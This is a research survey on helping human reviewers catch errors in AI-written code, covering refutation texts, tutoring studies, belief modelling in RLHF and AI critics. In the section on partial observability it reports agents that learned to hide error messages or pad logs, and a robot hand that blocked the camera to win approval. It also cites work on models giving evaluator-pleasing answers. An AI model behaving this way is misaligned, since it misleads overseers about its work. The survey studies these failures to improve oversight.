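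### Why teaching people about AI errors had limited success

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the exam-question experiment failed. One possibility was that a language model's errors are too scattered to teach. To check, they grouped questions by topic and calculated two numbers for each group. Coverage is the group's share of all the model's errors, and the error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. A topic is worth teaching if both are high enough.

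On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 got at least one answer in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5) on each of five topics, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one such topic, which covered 11.2% of its errors. If this trend continues, people will have fewer lessons to learn about newer models, but those lessons will prevent a smaller share of the models' errors.

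Finding the topics automatically was harder. Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm did not reliably recover the known topics. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came closer, but results varied between datasets. Participants in the earlier experiment may therefore have learned poor descriptions of where GPT-3.5 failed.

Stringham and colleagues also questioned measuring success by accuracy, because a person may correctly realise that the AI is unreliable on a question but be unable to answer it themselves. When the researchers instead asked participants to predict whether the AI would get a question right, teaching did help. This measure suits reviewing quite well. A reviewer who knows that an author model often gets payment retries wrong can send the patch to a specialist, even if they can't find the fault.

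### What both methods need to get right

Model reconciliation and Mozannar's method both depend on a roughly accurate picture of the person. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot has the person's exact model, in the same format as its own. Suppose the reviewer of the safe payment patch already knows K and E, and objects only because they don't know F. If the assistant treats them as never having heard of the identifier, it will explain K, and they will still reject the patch.

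The 2021 work by Mozannar and colleagues gives some idea of how accurate the picture has to be. They simulated people who were better than the AI but trusted it too much, and measured how far their accuracy fell short of the best possible after 30 teaching examples:

| What the algorithm knew about the person | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Their ability on each topic and their habits of reliance | 6.4 |
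| Their ability only | 6.9 |
| Their habits only | 13.5 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

In tests on simulated learners, the algorithm lost most of its benefit when it had no information about what the learners were good at, but little when it had no information about when they already relied on the AI. A rough estimate of ability was enough, since the estimated chance of error on each topic could be off by up to 0.25 with no noticeable loss. The simulated learners behaved as the theory assumed, so real reviewers may be harder to teach.

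The system's own beliefs also have to be true. Requiring a system to say only what it believes prevents it from lying, but not from being mistaken. The conditions for a complete or monotonic explanation compare the person's model only with the system's, not with the real world. Suppose the assistant learned F from an out-of-date comment, and the patch actually retries for 48 hours. The assistant tells the reviewer K and F, and the reviewer approves. The explanation passes the test for stability, because nothing else the assistant believes would overturn it. But if a retry arrives after 30 hours, the service no longer has the identifier and charges the customer again. The reviewer had been right to reject the patch, and the assistant persuaded them to approve it.

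The equivalent requirement for Mozannar's method is a collection of cases with known right answers, which are needed to calculate which rule would prevent more errors. Such cases are scarce for work that nobody can test, and a company would need new ones for each new author model.

Some researchers have tried to relax the assumption that the system is right. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a person and a robot update each other through conversation, because neither is likely to start with a complete model. But a study described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) covers only cases in which both models are correct but incomplete, so neither side has a false belief to correct.

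Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, allow for the robot being wrong. Their system controls a robotic arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the arm can't open a drawer, a language model compares the question with the robot's information about objects and actions and looks for where the user and the robot disagree, without needing a full model of the user. The robot may explain that it believes the drawer is already open, and the user can reply that it is closed.

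In the simplest case, the system then replaces the robot's belief with the user's. This makes sense when the user can see the drawer, but it would be risky with a mistaken reviewer, because the assistant would adopt the reviewer's mistake. When the robot can't find an object, Besch and colleagues also have it suggest moving the wheelchair to give its camera a better view. An assistant and a reviewer who disagree about how long the payment patch keeps retrying could similarly run the patch against a simulated payment service that never replies, and see when it stops retrying.

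## Whether correcting a specific misunderstanding works

An assistant can correctly identify a reviewer's false belief, choose a correction that should change the verdict, and still fail to convince the reviewer. Diagnosing each reviewer may also be unnecessary if a plain explanation of how payments work would correct most of them, whatever they had misunderstood. Education researchers have tested whether it helps to name a false belief as well as explain the truth, and whether it helps to diagnose which false belief a particular pupil has. The results are better for naming false beliefs than for diagnosing each pupil.

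### Refutation text

A refutation text states a common false belief, says that it is false, and explains what is true and why. For the payment patch, it might read:

> Many programmers assume that a timeout means no charge went through. This is wrong. A timeout means only that no reply arrived. The payment service may have charged the card before its reply was lost, so resending the request can charge the customer twice.

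An ordinary explanation would contain only the last two sentences. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes one theory of why the first two might help. In this theory, an old belief stays in memory after someone learns a new one, and either may come to mind later. Reading the two side by side makes the conflict obvious and gives the true one a better chance of coming to mind next time. Without this comparison, the payment reviewer could agree that replies sometimes get lost and never connect this with the patch.

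Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants and found that people who read a refutation text ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who read a text on the same content that did not refute anything. The difference between the groups therefore measures what refutation adds to an explanation. It was 0.37 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of scores. If half of those who read the ordinary text understood a point well enough to pass a test on it, about 64% of those who read the refutation text would pass. A smaller meta-analysis from 2022, with 44 comparisons and 3,869 people, found an effect of 0.41, which would raise the figure to about 66%.

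Other studies test only whether a correction works better than no correction, which is easier to show. In *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, a 2026 experiment, the refutation text explained that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, while the comparison group read about e-learning. This design can't show that naming the misconception helped.

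### Where refutation helps

Danielson and colleagues examined 26 features of the studies that might make refutation more or less effective. None made a reliable difference. These are some of the results for beliefs measured after reading:

| Type of study | Number of studies | Advantage of refutation text (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded people who already had accurate beliefs | 16 | 0.37 |
| Did not exclude them | 55 | 0.42 |
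| Controversial topic | 33 | 0.46 |
| Other topic | 35 | 0.39 |
| Questions with set answers | 46 | 0.45 |
| Questions with open answers | 26 | 0.39 |

The first two rows are the most relevant here because refutation worked about as well when researchers had not checked their readers' beliefs as when they had. The texts addressed common misconceptions, which many readers would have held anyway. A company that knows its reviewers often misunderstand timeouts could therefore show all of them the text above without first checking what each one believes.

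Danielson and colleagues found no evidence that corrections cause widespread backfiring, which agrees with other recent research. The worry is that repeating a false belief to correct it may make it more familiar, or introduce it to people who never held it.

They describe the advantage of refutation text as consistent, which is a little generous. They estimate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, where a negative number means that the ordinary text did better. Five of the 44 comparisons in the 2022 meta-analysis were negative. Refutation works better in some settings than others, and nobody has worked out why. The effect may also be somewhat smaller than the published figures suggest. In the 2022 analysis, journal articles averaged 0.45 and dissertations only 0.11, and correcting for studies that seemed to be missing lowered the overall figure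 to 0.28. Danielson and colleagues searched harder for unpublished work and found a smaller gap (0.39 for published studies and 0.31 for unpublished ones), so the benefit is probably real but modest.

The benefit can last. In the 2022 analysis, it was 0.39 in tests on the same day and 0.43 in tests between eight days and a month later, though only two comparisons went beyond a month. Individual studies vary more. Danielson and colleagues cite one in which the advantage remained after six months and another, on myths about autism, in which it faded even among participants who knew a lot about the subject.

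Correcting what people believe about a subject may not change how they feel about it. Across seven studies, refutation had no reliable effect on attitudes (0.08). This could be a problem when a reviewer rejects a sound patch because they think nobody should trust AI with payment code. That view is partly a belief about the author model's record, which evidence could correct, but it is also partly an attitude, which may not change.

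People can also learn a correction without using it. *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students' and Teachers' Later Reasoning* measures learning and use separately by asking people whether a claim about learning is true and then whether they agree with someone who acts on it, such as a student who identifies as a "kinesthetic learner" and decides to be physically active while studying. The researchers expected feedback to change answers to the first kind of question but not the second. A company could test its reviewers the same way by asking what a timeout means and then giving them a patch that resends refunds.

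Some evidence suggests that correcting people's beliefs can change what they do. In *Optimizing self-organized study orders*, students wrongly believed that it is best to study one category at a time, when mixing examples from several categories usually works better. The researchers refuted this belief and also prompted students to think about how they were learning. Students then mixed categories more often. The researchers tested them on bird species as well as the paintings they had started with. Because students also received the prompts, the refutation may not have been enough by itself.

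### Beliefs that people are sure of

Reviewers who are confident in a misunderstanding may be easier to correct than those who are guessing, though the evidence is from tests of general knowledge. In a 2001 study, the psychologists Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, told them the right answers, and tested them again. People were more likely to correct the errors they had been sure of than those they had guessed, which is called the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that being wrong about something you were sure of is surprising, so you pay more attention to the right answer. Another is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where a new fact is easier to remember.

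This is good news if it also applies to reviewing, because the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In 2011 Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found that the effect was still present after a week. But people had forgotten some of the corrections by then, and when they had, they were more likely to return to their original error if they had been confident of it.

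General-knowledge questions also have short answers that nobody in the experiment has reason to dispute. A person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia only has to replace one name with another. The payment reviewer has to understand why a familiar idea about timeouts is wrong and what that means for the patch, and may decide that the assistant is mistaken. Surprise at a correction can lead people to argue with it as well as attend to it.

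People seem to find it harder to give up a belief after arguing for it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, covers experiments that gave people false information and then corrected it. The corrections had large effects (between 1.14 and 1.33), but much of the false belief persisted (0.75 to 1.06). More of it persisted when people had come up with reasons to support it. This is another reason for an assistant to ask reviewers for predictions before asking them to justify a verdict.

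### Diagnosis against reteaching

The main evidence against diagnosing individuals comes from *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989). Derek Sleeman had spent years building PIXIE, a tutoring program that diagnosed pupils' algebra errors, so he had no obvious reason to want diagnosis to fail.

*Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) defines the two kinds of help that the studies compared. In model-based remediation, the tutor tells pupils what they did wrong and then shows them the correct method. In reteaching, the tutor shows only the correct method. For example, if a pupil turns x + 3 = 8 into x = 8 + 3, a tutor using model-based remediation would point out that the pupil moved the 3 across the equals sign without changing its sign, then show how to subtract 3 from both sides. A tutor using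 reteaching would show only the subtraction.

*Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) summarises a series of studies in which human tutors either addressed students' specific errors or explained the right method again, while a control group got neither. Both kinds of help worked better than none, and they worked equally well. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that when teaching is mainly about rules and procedures, a conventional program that explains the right method would do as well as an intelligent one that diagnoses errors.

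The two groups differed only in whether the tutor discussed the pupil's own error, and doing so seems to have added nothing. This is a serious challenge for diagnostic tutors, because most of the work in them goes into the diagnosis.

Nicolson ran a similar comparison with a program called SUMIT, which taught subtraction to a class of nine-year-olds. He divided the class into two groups with matching test scores and gave each group a different version of the program. Each child used it for two half-hour sessions. Both versions sounded a warning when a child made a mistake. The diagnostic version then gave a short hint about the likely cause. In an addition problem, for example, a child who forgot to carry would see a reminder to add the 1 carried from the units. The other version gave the message "Bad luck, please try again", and explained the correct method after three errors or if the child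 asked for help.

Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The diagnostic group did, however, get rid of significantly more bugs. Most of the benefit went to a few children who started with low scores, including one who went from 5 to 30 out of 30.

Nicolson's comparison differed from that of Sleeman and colleagues, whose reteaching group got a full explanation of the correct method. Nicolson's non-diagnostic group often got only a request to try again, whereas the diagnostic hints also told children what to do next. Some of the diagnostic group's advantage may therefore have come from getting useful help sooner.

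### Why the results might differ

Nicolson suggests several reasons why diagnosis helped in his study and not in the earlier ones. SUMIT's hints were brief, while the algebra tutors' discussions of errors were long and left less time for the correct method. SUMIT's diagnoses came from a large collection of mistakes children had made with an earlier version of the program, so they were probably well suited to its pupils. Human tutors also vary in what they say, which makes a small difference between two kinds of teaching harder to detect.

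The kind of pupil may matter too. A pupil who understands the method but makes a slip only needs to know that something is wrong. Nicolson thinks that a weaker pupil who gets the same message may invent a faulty repair, which then becomes another bug to remove. Something similar could happen if the assistant tells the payment reviewer only that the patch is unsafe. The reviewer could decide that the patch retries too many times and approve a new version that retries once, which can still charge the customer twice.

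Another possible explanation is that pupils' errors change. A pupil who has already switched to a different wrong method gains nothing from discussing the old one, but can still benefit from being taught the correct method.

Of the possible explanations for these differing results, the kind of task matters most for reviewing. Sleeman and colleagues limited their conclusion to procedures. A pupil who learns the correct steps for solving an equation can simply use them, whatever was wrong with the old ones. A false belief about how something works is harder to replace, because people use it to interpret what they hear next. A reviewer who thinks a timeout means no charge could hear a full explanation of identifiers and conclude they are a sensible precaution for some other situation. Refutation text is designed for such beliefs, which may be why it has a measurable advantage over plain explanation,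 whereas discussing algebra errors had none. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment described here compares the two kinds of task directly.

Later research did not settle the matter. Shute (1995), in *SMART*, calls the evidence equivocal, citing two studies that found no advantage in correcting specific errors, including the one by Sleeman and colleagues, and several that found an advantage for more personalised help. Her own system divided a statistics course into small pieces of knowledge and skill, estimated which ones each student had mastered, and retaught the missing ones, without trying to list every misconception. An assistant could do the same with reviewers, by working out that a reviewer needs to know more about timeouts without deciding exactly what they believe.

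### An AI that discussed each wrong answer

Language models make it much easier to respond to each person's reasoning. *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in a randomised trial with 165 physics students, of whom 141 provided usable results. The idea came partly from research in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

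Students first took a test based on the Force Concept Inventory, in which each wrong option matches a common misconception. For every question they got wrong, they explained their reasoning. Students in the treatment group then had a short conversation about the question with GPT-4o, which had received the correct answer, the student's answer and a summary of the student's explanation. Its instructions were to correct the misconception step by step. The control group talked to the AI about the history of physics. Everyone then took the original inventory:

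| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Second test | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 27.6% | 47.9% |

The treatment group got about three more questions right out of 30. This is a substantial gain from up to 40 minutes of conversation, especially since the students had already studied the subject for half a semester. But the control group did not discuss the physics at all, so the trial shows only that talking about one's mistakes with an AI works better than talking about something else. A good general lesson might have worked just as well.

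Some evidence suggests that diagnosis contributed little to the gain. Six physics graduate students read all 822 conversations and thought the AI often failed to identify the student's particular misconception and instead gave a long, general explanation of the problem, which is closer to reteaching. They judged that it explained the key concept clearly in about 55% of conversations, touched on it in 25%, left it out in 9% and got it wrong in 11%. Yet students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test in all four cases. Weijers and colleagues suggest that students benefited mainly from thinking a question through and discussing it.

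Students had been told beforehand that the AI could get up to 40% of the questions wrong and that they should treat it as a fallible peer, which may have encouraged them to check what it told them. Even so, in 6% of conversations the student accepted the AI's explanation and appeared to learn the concept incorrectly. Students rated 91% of the conversations as helpful, although nearly 20% contained at least one statement that was definitely false.

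GPT-4o is an old model. Without the answer key, it got 59% of the first test right, while OpenAI's later o3 model got 83%. Today's models would make fewer mistakes about school physics, but reviewers need help with harder material, which may have no answer key.

### From lessons to verdicts

A reviewer has to decide about the patch today, while a teacher can wait several weeks for a correction to take effect. The most relevant results therefore come from tests that people took soon after a correction, and these are fairly encouraging. Refutation text had an advantage on the same day, and the physics students improved within a single session. Whether a correction lasts for a month matters more to a company that wants its reviewers to need less help over time.

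A verdict is also a choice between two options, and people can understand a subject better without choosing differently. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts wrote better explanations than readers of ordinary texts but did no better on true-or-false questions. In the larger body of research, however, the advantage was about the same for questions with set answers as for open ones. A reviewer who can now explain timeouts correctly may still not reject the patch, so the assistant should state the consequence for the patch as well as the general fact.

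The greater difference is that an assistant, unlike a teacher, may be wrong about the subject and so replace a true belief with a false one. If the assistant is wrong only about what the reviewer believes, the correction wastes time and may suggest a false belief that the reviewer never had. Nearly all the experiments on refutation used texts that experts had good reason to think were true, so these experiments can't show how often people would resist a false refutation. The features that make a true correction persuasive might well make a false one persuasive too.

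How sure should an assistant be before it aims a correction at one belief? Let *t* be the probability that the reviewer ends up with the right view after a correction aimed at a belief they really hold, *w* the probability after one aimed at a belief they don't hold, and *e* the probability after a general explanation. Aiming at a specific belief is the better choice if the probability that the diagnosis is right is greater than:

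(*e* − *w*) ÷ (*t* − *w*)

Suppose *e* is 0.50 and *t* is 0.64, as in the earlier illustration of the refutation effect. If a misdirected correction does little harm (*w* = 0.40), the assistant should aim at a specific belief whenever its diagnosis is more than 42% likely to be right. If a misdirected correction confuses people badly (*w* = 0.20), the threshold rises to 68%. Because naming the right belief helps only modestly, the threshold depends largely on how much harm naming the wrong one does, and researchers have done much less to measure that harm.

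When several faulty methods could explain a pupil's answer, the original version of PIXIE retaught the correct method, because Moore and Sleeman thought that giving no specific help was better than correcting an error the pupil might not have made. When there was only one diagnosis, the program showed the pupil the suspected method and asked whether it resembled what they had done. It discussed the error only if they said yes. A later version also examined the pupil's working and, if necessary, asked them to solve the problem again in more detail.

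An assistant could likewise ask a reviewer, "Are you assuming that no charge went through because no reply arrived?" and correct that belief only if the reviewer agrees. If the reviewer says no, the assistant can still explain what happens when a reply gets lost. Moore and Sleeman found that this approach can give pupils a lot to read, and that pupils often said no. A reviewer who says no may be mistaken about their own reasoning or reluctant to admit the error. But the question takes only a few seconds to answer, and it lets the reviewer reject a wrong diagnosis before the assistant acts on it.

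## Adjusting for a misunderstanding without correcting the reviewer

Any correction may confuse a reviewer or talk them out of a true belief. When a company wants verdicts only to train a model, it can avoid that risk by leaving the reviewer's beliefs alone and changing how it interprets the verdicts. Lang and Forré (2025) propose this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

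In 2017, researchers used people's judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and people approved because they believed it had grasped the ball. Taken at face value, their approval teaches the hand to block the camera, but given what they believed, it shows that they value grasping. Likewise, the payment reviewer approved the patch because they thought it would rescue failed orders and charge each customer once. Their approval is good evidence that they want this outcome, but poor evidence that they want this patch.

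### From beliefs to values

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, the aspects that a reviewer might care about. Each feature has a value, which is negative if the reviewer wants to avoid the feature. The reviewer's feedback depends on which features they believe are present. A human belief model describes mathematically how the reviewer forms these beliefs from what they see.

The payment patch has two features that matter when a reply gets lost: "task done" (the order goes through) and "harm caused" (the customer pays twice). Let *T* and *H* be their values to the reviewer. For a patch *x*, let *t*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) be 1 if the patch really has the feature and 0 if not, and let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities that the reviewer gives to each. Then:

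reviewer's score for *x* = *p*(*x*) × *T* + *q*(*x*) × *H*

true worth of *x* = *t*(*x*) × *T* + *h*(*x*) × *H*

The true worth is the score that the reviewer would give if they knew what the patch does.

Suppose that *T* is 10 and *H* is −30, and that a training system has to discover this from the reviewer's scores. Patch A resends the request with an identifier, and patch B is the original, without one. The reviewer thinks both will complete the order and harm nobody, so each gets a score of 10. If the system assumes that the reviewer knows what the patches do, it has two equations:

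A: *T* = 10

B: *T* + *H* = 10

The only solution has *H* = 0, so the system learns that the reviewer doesn't mind double charges. If it uses the reviewer's actual beliefs, the equations become:

A: *T* + 0 × *H* = 10

B: *T* + 0 × *H* = 10

The system no longer draws the wrong conclusion, but it still can't tell which conclusion is right, because any value of *H* fits. More approvals of such patches wouldn't help, since each would give the same equation.

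Now the reviewer judges patch C, which resends the request when the payment service has replied that the charge is "pending". They think there is a one-in-two chance that the customer will pay twice, and give it −5:

C: *T* + ½ × *H* = −5

Since *T* is 10, *H* must be −30, and the true worth of patch B is 10 − 30 = −20. The system can now train the author model to avoid patches like B, even though the reviewer approved B and still doesn't know what is wrong with it. How often patch C really charges twice doesn't affect this calculation, because the score depends only on what the reviewer expects.

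### What feedback leaves undetermined

Lang and Forré call whatever the feedback cannot settle the ambiguity. Imagine changing the two values by *dT* and *dH*. The feedback cannot reveal the change if, for every patch the reviewer judges:

*p*(*x*) × *dT* + *q*(*x*) × *dH* = 0

Mathematicians call the set of all such invisible changes a kernel. With only patches A and B, it contains every change to *H* that leaves *T* alone. A belief model is complete if each invisible change also makes no difference to what any patch is really worth:

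*t*(*x*) × *dT* + *h*(*x*) × *dH* = 0

With only A and B, the model is incomplete, because B does charge twice and how good it is depends on *H*. Adding C makes the model complete. It would also be complete if no patch could cause a double charge, because *H* would then not affect how good any patch is. So for the model to be complete, feedback only has to settle the values that affect how good some possible output is.

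A company could sometimes remove ambiguity by asking a hypothetical question, such as "How bad would it be if the order went through but the customer paid twice?" The reviewer can answer without knowing that patch B does this, and the answer gives *T* + *H* directly. The question may make them suspicious of the patch, but their answer is useful even if they don't change their mind about timeouts.

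### When people see only part of the behaviour

The proposal grew out of work on partial observability, where people see only some of what an AI system does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages, while a person sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If they seldom suspect hiding, training rewards the agent for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the person overestimate how well it did. In another example, successful installations leave no message, and a sceptical person assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. This is overjustification, in which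 the agent accepts a real drawback to make a good impression.

They proved that when standard training on such feedback prefers the wrong behaviour, it produces at least one of these two faults. (The proof assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the person.) They then tried giving the training system the person's exact beliefs, using a simulated person:

| What the person makes of a silent log | Standard training | Training that uses the person's beliefs |
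|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs without hiding errors | Skips the installation (best) |
| 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs quietly (best) |
| 10% chance of a quiet success | Produces long logs | Installs quietly (best) |

Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that used the person's beliefs found it in three cases out of four. In the first row, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so feedback determines only the average value of the two. The second row was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The theory explains the other two successes, both of which involved a simulated person whose beliefs the system knew exactly.

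Nobody will know a real reviewer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when the beliefs leave no ambiguity about those values, but the guarantee weakens as the beliefs get closer to leaving ambiguity. If the system thinks the reviewer gave patch C a 60% chance of harm when they gave it 50%, it will infer that *H* is −25 instead of −30, and still reject patch B. But if the reviewer had given C only a 5% chance of harm, their score would have been 8.5. A system that made the same ten-point error, and took this belief to be 15%, would infer that *H* is −10 and that patch B is worth 0.

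A mistake about patch B would be worse. If the system has the correct *p* and *q* for A and C but assumes the reviewer understood the danger in B, no values fit all three scores. The closest fit, by least squares, is *T* = 5 and *H* = 0, so the system again gives double charges no weight. It predicts a score of 5 for every patch, but the real scores were 10, 10 and −5. The company could at least take this poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with its reviewer model.

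### Using a model's representations in place of the reviewer's beliefs

A person doesn't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so Lang and colleagues suggested modelling only the features people care about. Someone still has to list those features. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with what they call belief model covering. One belief model covers another if fixed weighted sums of its features reproduce the other's features, both as they are and as the reviewer believes them to be.

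For example, a reviewer may care about overcharging, while the system has separate features for charging twice and charging the wrong amount. If the two never happen together, their sum is the overcharging feature, so a value of −30 for overcharging becomes −30 for each. When a model covers the reviewer's true belief model and is complete, any values that fit the feedback will give every output its correct worth, even though the system never identifies the reviewer's concepts.

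Adding features to a model makes it easier to cover the reviewer's concepts but harder to collect complete feedback. Suppose a reviewer has scored only double charges. In a model with one feature for all overcharging, those scores show how much the reviewer minds overcharging. A larger model with a separate feature for wrong amounts would still have no feedback about those.

Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve many purposes. As it reads a patch, such a model computes long lists of numbers, its internal representations, which may encode whether the patch is safe. The proposal would work roughly like this:

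1. An adapted copy of the model, which imitates the reviewer's beliefs, reads each patch that the reviewer scored.
2. The training system finds a weight for each number in the copy's representation so that the weighted sum predicts the reviewer's scores. Researchers call this a linear probe.
3. A version that hasn't taken on the reviewer's mistakes reads a patch, and the system applies the same weights to its representation. The result is the adjusted score.

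For patch B, the second step should give about 10 and the third about −20. This requires the adapted copy to reproduce the reviewer's beliefs, which is hard for models because they often make mistakes about which facts each character in a story knows. The numbers also have to mean the same thing in both versions, or the weights will not carry over. And the better-informed version has to account for the possibility that replies get lost. If it has the reviewer's misconception, the two scores will agree and nobody will notice a problem.

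No published experiment seems to have tried this proposal. The evidence for it comes from proofs and the small simulation from 2024, in which the beliefs were known and no model had to imitate them.

### Separating what people want from what they believe

A reviewer who approves patch B may not know about the double charge, or may know about it and not mind. Lang and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, without further assumptions, a system cannot use people's choices to learn both what they value and how they choose.

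Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, found assumptions that let a system learn what a person wants from their choices between short clips, even when those choices rest on a mistaken belief. For example, a person compares two clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. They prefer the one in which it moves left, towards the edge, because they wrongly believe that it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A system that assumes the person knows the grid will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead model each choice as depending on both the reward so far and what the person expects to follow from the robot's final position. The system learns both from the choices, so the false belief affects the learned expectation while the learned reward still reflects what the person wants. The paper proves that this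 works under two conditions on how the person's preferences relate to one another, and recovers the right rewards in simulations with mistaken beliefs.

Their method allows for people's mistakes about what happens next but assumes that they correctly see what has happened so far. It would not help with the robot hand, because those reviewers misread the video. It might help with the payment patch if reviewers also compared cases where a customer visibly pays twice.

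Other researchers adjust feedback without asking why it is wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the answer reports the person's true preference rather than its opposite. Training uses an answer with a weight of 1 as given, ignores one with a weight of ½, and reverses one with a weight of 0. A low weight could undo a mistaken preference for patch B, but it wouldn't predict that the same reviewer will misjudge a patch that resends refunds. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each person's reliability and systematic errors from disagreements between people, so it would reveal little about a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

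Modelling reviewers' beliefs may also be wasted effort when few of their judgements depend on a false one. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a system predicted which of 24 places an agent was heading for. It did about as well without modelling the agent's beliefs, probably because the agent thought at most five of the places were closed. But average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, serious mistakes, and a false belief about timeouts might barely affect it.

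All these methods assume the person has a settled preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption and proposes checking whether people give the same answer at different times and when the wording or order changes. A reviewer who scores patch C at −5 on Monday and 5 on Thursday may have no fixed value for *H*.

### Correcting the feedback or the person

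Adjusting the feedback takes none of the reviewer's time and puts no pressure on them to agree with an assistant. It can also be applied to feedback already given. A company that discovers in March that its reviewers misunderstand timeouts can reinterpret the approvals they gave in January, whereas teaching them in March would help only with later patches. If the adjustment is accurate, an author model gains nothing by exploiting the reviewer's mistake, just as the robot hand would gain nothing by blocking the camera.

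But the reviewer never gets a chance to object. Suppose they approved patch B because they know this payment service rejects a second charge for the same order. A system that assumes they have the usual misconception will turn a correct approval into a score of −20. In model reconciliation, the person at least hears the explanation and can say it is wrong.

Even perfect adjustment would not guarantee an honest author model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy can guarantee an honest AI system if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct. The system may learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept instead of reporting what it believes, and the two strategies can look identical throughout training.

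Adjustment also leaves the reviewer mistaken, so the company has to adjust for the same belief again when the next patch resends a refund. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found that people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities affected which behaviour they preferred, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. Their theory links better training results to a smaller mismatch between what people believe and what they ideally should believe.

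When the reviewer's approval sends the patch straight into the shop's program, reinterpreting that approval afterwards is too late for the customers who pay twice. The company could have the system block any patch with a negative adjusted score, but the system would then be making the decision the company had asked a person to make. The company could instead use the adjusted score to decide when to interrupt the reviewer. A gap between 10 and −20 is a good reason to ask the reviewer, before the patch goes live, what happens if the reply gets lost.

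## What experiments with assisted reviewers have found

No published experiment seems to have diagnosed what individual reviewers misunderstood about an AI model's output, corrected it, and measured whether their verdicts improved. Researchers have tested other kinds of help, such as lists of possible faults, search results, suggestions about what to look up, and arguments between two AI models. None of these starts from a reviewer's false belief. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes a little closer with the idea of explaining an AI's recommendations when a person's trust in it is low. But two reviewers who distrust the same patch for different reasons would get the same explanation.

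These experiments still show which kinds of help reviewers use well and how much a diagnostic assistant would have to achieve to be worth building.

### AI-written critiques

In early experiments, an AI model listed an output's faults for the reviewer. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model adds in its critique that the kingdom is in a video game. Reviewers found about 50% more faults with the help of AI-written critiques. When a summary's author had meant to mislead, reviewers with critiques also found the intended fault 50% more often.

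McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Their model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who used its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

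A critique can lead a reviewer to the right decision without identifying what they misunderstand. If a critic writes "When the reply is lost, this patch charges the customer twice", the payment reviewer may well reject the patch, whatever they believed before. A diagnostic assistant therefore has to do better than a good critique, not just better than no help. It might do so when the reviewer dismisses the critique. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT often deleted some of its comments, which is sensible when some of the bugs are imaginary. Someone who is sure that a timeout means no charge could think the double charge is imaginary too, and delete the comment about it. An assistant that knew about this belief could explain why it is false.

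### Evidence without a verdict

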